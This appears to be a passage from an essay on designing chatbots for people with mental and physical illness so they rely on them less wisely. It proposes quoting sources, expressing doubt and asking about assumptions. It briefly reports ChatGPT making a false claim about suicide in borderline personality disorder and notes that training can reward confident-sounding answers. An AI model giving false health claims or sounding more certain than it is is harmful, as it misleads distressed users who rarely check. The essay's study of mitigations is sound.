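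Citing sources could help with factual questions about an illness. For example, a link to a reliable figure could have exposed ChatGPT's false claim about suicide among people with borderline personality disorder. Because few people open links, and a distressed person may have even less energy to do so, the chatbot should probably quote the relevant sentence beside its answer. But no source can settle whether someone should leave a partner or confront a parent.

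A chatbot's first-person doubt takes almost no effort to read, which helps people who are exhausted or can't concentrate. In the medical experiment, though, people who read it could look for the answer themselves. Someone who has nobody else to ask may be left with only the doubt, so the chatbot should also name somebody they could contact. It shouldn't express doubt when it urges someone to get emergency help, since that could make them reject the advice they most need.

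Delays and compulsory questions seem unsuitable in a crisis, but a version of Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions might help at calmer moments. For instance, before advising someone with fibromyalgia to stay active, the chatbot Zenny could have asked what might make that difficult. Such a question might also help people who are less sure of their own judgement to correct a chatbot's assumptions.

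Developers could also change the chatbot so that less depends on its user. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that empathetic language can make a system seem more competent than it is, and that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. Training models to sound less certain when they are less reliable would protect people who never check anything. Making models less warm is harder to justify for people with depression and social anxiety, who said warmth was much of what they valued. Developers could instead keep the warmth and have a separate system check factual claims before the reply appears, but that system would need testing on both right and wrong answers.
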